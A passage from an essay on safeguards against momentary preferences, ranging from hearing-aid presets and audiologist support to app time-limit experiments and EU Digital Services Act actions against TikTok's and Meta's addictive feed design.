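Asking the wearer again after a month or two shows whether their taste has changed, though the answer is more informative if they have tried the alternative again in the meantime.

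Manchaiah and colleagues ask whether buyers could test for themselves if a hearing aid is helping while they can still return it. They mention a spoken digits-in-noise test that people can take by phone or online. This would be convenient, but a self-test meant to detect low gain should include soft speech in quiet, because gain makes much less difference in noise.

All these methods leave the choice with the user. Their price is attention, plus some days with a setting the person likes less.

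### Vetted menus and someone to turn to

Expert-built presets prevent users from choosing the worst settings, but how well they protect users depends on the quality of the presets. Itatani and Zavaglia describe a study of 30 adults in which preprogrammed over-the-counter hearing aids did not make conversation more efficient. Sentence recognition was already near its maximum without the aids, and it was lower with the default programme.

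A menu of presets restricts people most when none of the presets suits their hearing. Those people need access to finer controls or to a professional.

Professionals also catch problems that no setting can solve. About one in ten American adults has excessive or impacted earwax, and a person with a blocked ear may keep turning up a hearing aid that needs cleaning. Manchaiah and colleagues point out that buyers of over-the-counter (OTC) aids have to recognise their own hearing loss, rule out ear disease, and choose, fit, learn to handle and fix the device themselves. Itatani and Zavaglia report that many older adults make errors when fitting their own aids, and that most OTC users still seek professional support.

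The helper does not always have to be an audiologist. In Khayelitsha, a township in South Africa, community health workers fitted 25 people with preset aids, and 92 per cent called the aids extremely helpful. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that such a service can work but not how much the helpers added. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, a short session with an audiologist at the start made no measurable difference. Help might do more if it came when something had gone wrong, for instance when the aid's log showed a drop in daily use from eight hours to one. Offering help does not restrict users' choices, but it costs money.

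### Limits that people set for themselves

Some people know what they want but fail to do it, and a safeguard can enforce their own decision. The best evidence comes from research on phone use. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and analysed results from 1,933. Everyone installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, total use of these averaged 153 minutes a day per person.

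The researchers gave a randomly chosen part of the group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could relax it on impulse. When time ran out, the app closed. Some users could then extend the limit at once, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and the rest could not extend it.

Participants did not have to set a limit and earned nothing for doing so, but 89 per cent set one that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had one in the last three weeks of the experiment. Over 12 weeks, access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. The limits would have saved 53 minutes a day if applied strictly to people's earlier habits. The difference arose mainly because people extended their limits. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

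This is much higher demand than the betting firm's lock button suggested. One reason is that the surveys asked people how much they wanted to use each app and encouraged them to set that as the limit. Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. This suggests that many people want limits but will not look for them in a settings menu.

A second treatment paid another randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day while the payments lasted, and 19 fewer in the three weeks afterwards. Use is therefore partly a habit, which Kleinberg's model of feeds left out. The researchers combined both treatments in a model and estimated that self-control problems caused 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. That estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade, whereas the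 22 minutes were measured directly.

The limits made people less likely to report things like losing sleep to their phones. The effect on overall wellbeing was small and could have been due to chance.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) explain in a later policy paper, *Digital addiction*, why a short delay may be better than a lock. A limit that nobody can lift will sometimes block an important message, and people may then abandon the tool. If temptation fades quickly, people who have to wait two minutes will mostly continue only when they have a reason to. The best length for the delay is not yet known.

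A hearing aid could use this idea for someone who wants to stick with a brighter setting but gives up every evening. The aid would turn the setting down as soon as they asked, since discomfort is a good reason, and return to the brighter setting the next morning.

### Rules for feeds

A time limit changes how long someone watches but not what the feed shows. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer, for each recommendation system, at least one version that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict what an individual likes. People can then leave a feed that wrongly predicts what they like, and anyone who likes the profiled feed can keep it.

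The option to switch off the algorithm is also a weak safeguard, because people have to find it and use it. Most participants in the X experiment had stayed with the default feed, and switching the algorithm off did not undo its influence on whom people followed.

The European Commission went further for children in its July 2025 guidelines, advising platforms to give more weight to what young users say they want than to what they watch, and to turn off features such as autoplay and push notifications by default. The guidelines are not binding in themselves, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform meets its legal duty to protect minors.

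Serious enforcement against feed design began in 2026. In February, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It preliminarily found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and suggested that the company phase out infinite scroll and add effective breaks, including at night. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. Meta could face a fine of up to $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*.

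The case most relevant to momentary preferences came on 6 November, when the European Commission objected to the way TikTok's feed shows more and more of whatever a user watches, even when the subject is sadness or body image (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, focusing on legal ones that seem harmless individually but may do harm through repetition. They found that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly ask for, not on signals such as viewing time. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*).

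All of these findings were preliminary, and the companies can contest them before the Commission decides on a fine of up to 6 per cent of global annual revenue. The findings show which changes the regulator wants, but not whether those changes would help.

Explicit requests would probably correct many of the errors that come from inferring people's wishes from what they watch, since a person may watch a distressing video to the end without wanting another. They would not correct all of them, because someone with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more dieting videos. Milli's simulation suggests that ranking by stated preference could also show people less from their political opponents. A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, would bar platforms from relying on engagement alone when they recommend content to children, but platforms could still combine it with other signals.

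### Paternalism, nagging and the vendor's interest

The charge of paternalism is strongest against rules that treat everyone alike. In the phone experiment, 42 per cent of people thought they used their phones the right amount, and a ban on infinite scroll would inconvenience them too. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems with social media cause losses of about $20 billion a year in the United States, but they cite estimates that a single platform can be worth $50 billion to over $300 billion a year to its users. They prefer optional tools, at least for adults. They would also distinguish features that people would reject if choosing in advance from features that are merely enjoyable, but they admit that researchers have not yet done this well.

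A loudness cap is easier to defend than an audibility floor, because hearing damage is irreversible and hardly anyone would choose it on reflection. Even if the floor only prompts the wearer, it favours speech over comfort, so a wearer who has said they want a quiet lunch should be able to switch it off.

Repeated prompts also become a nuisance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 wearers fall below the floor and ten of those have good reasons for their setting. Asking once interrupts ten people needlessly. Asking every week for a year interrupts them a total of 520 times, and by then the other ten have probably learned to dismiss the question as well. The Commission's complaint about TikTok's tools is that people can dismiss them too easily. That is compatible with limiting prompts, because friction that a user requested can be firm, while prompts that the user didn't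 request should appear only once or twice, with a reason, and the device should then accept the answer.

Vendors may be the harder problem, because each of these safeguards can serve the company that runs it. A hearing-aid maker that wants few returns has a motive to start new users on a gentle setting that pleases them until the return period ends. A prompt to "get expert help" may lead to a sales call, and a platform can claim that people prefer whatever keeps them watching. It is useful to check whether a safeguard ever recommends something that costs the company money, such as returning the aid or closing the app, and whether outsiders can test it. Allcott and colleagues call for giving independent researchers access to platforms' data, and a hearing-aid maker could publish its floor, its starting settings and how often people accept its suggestions.
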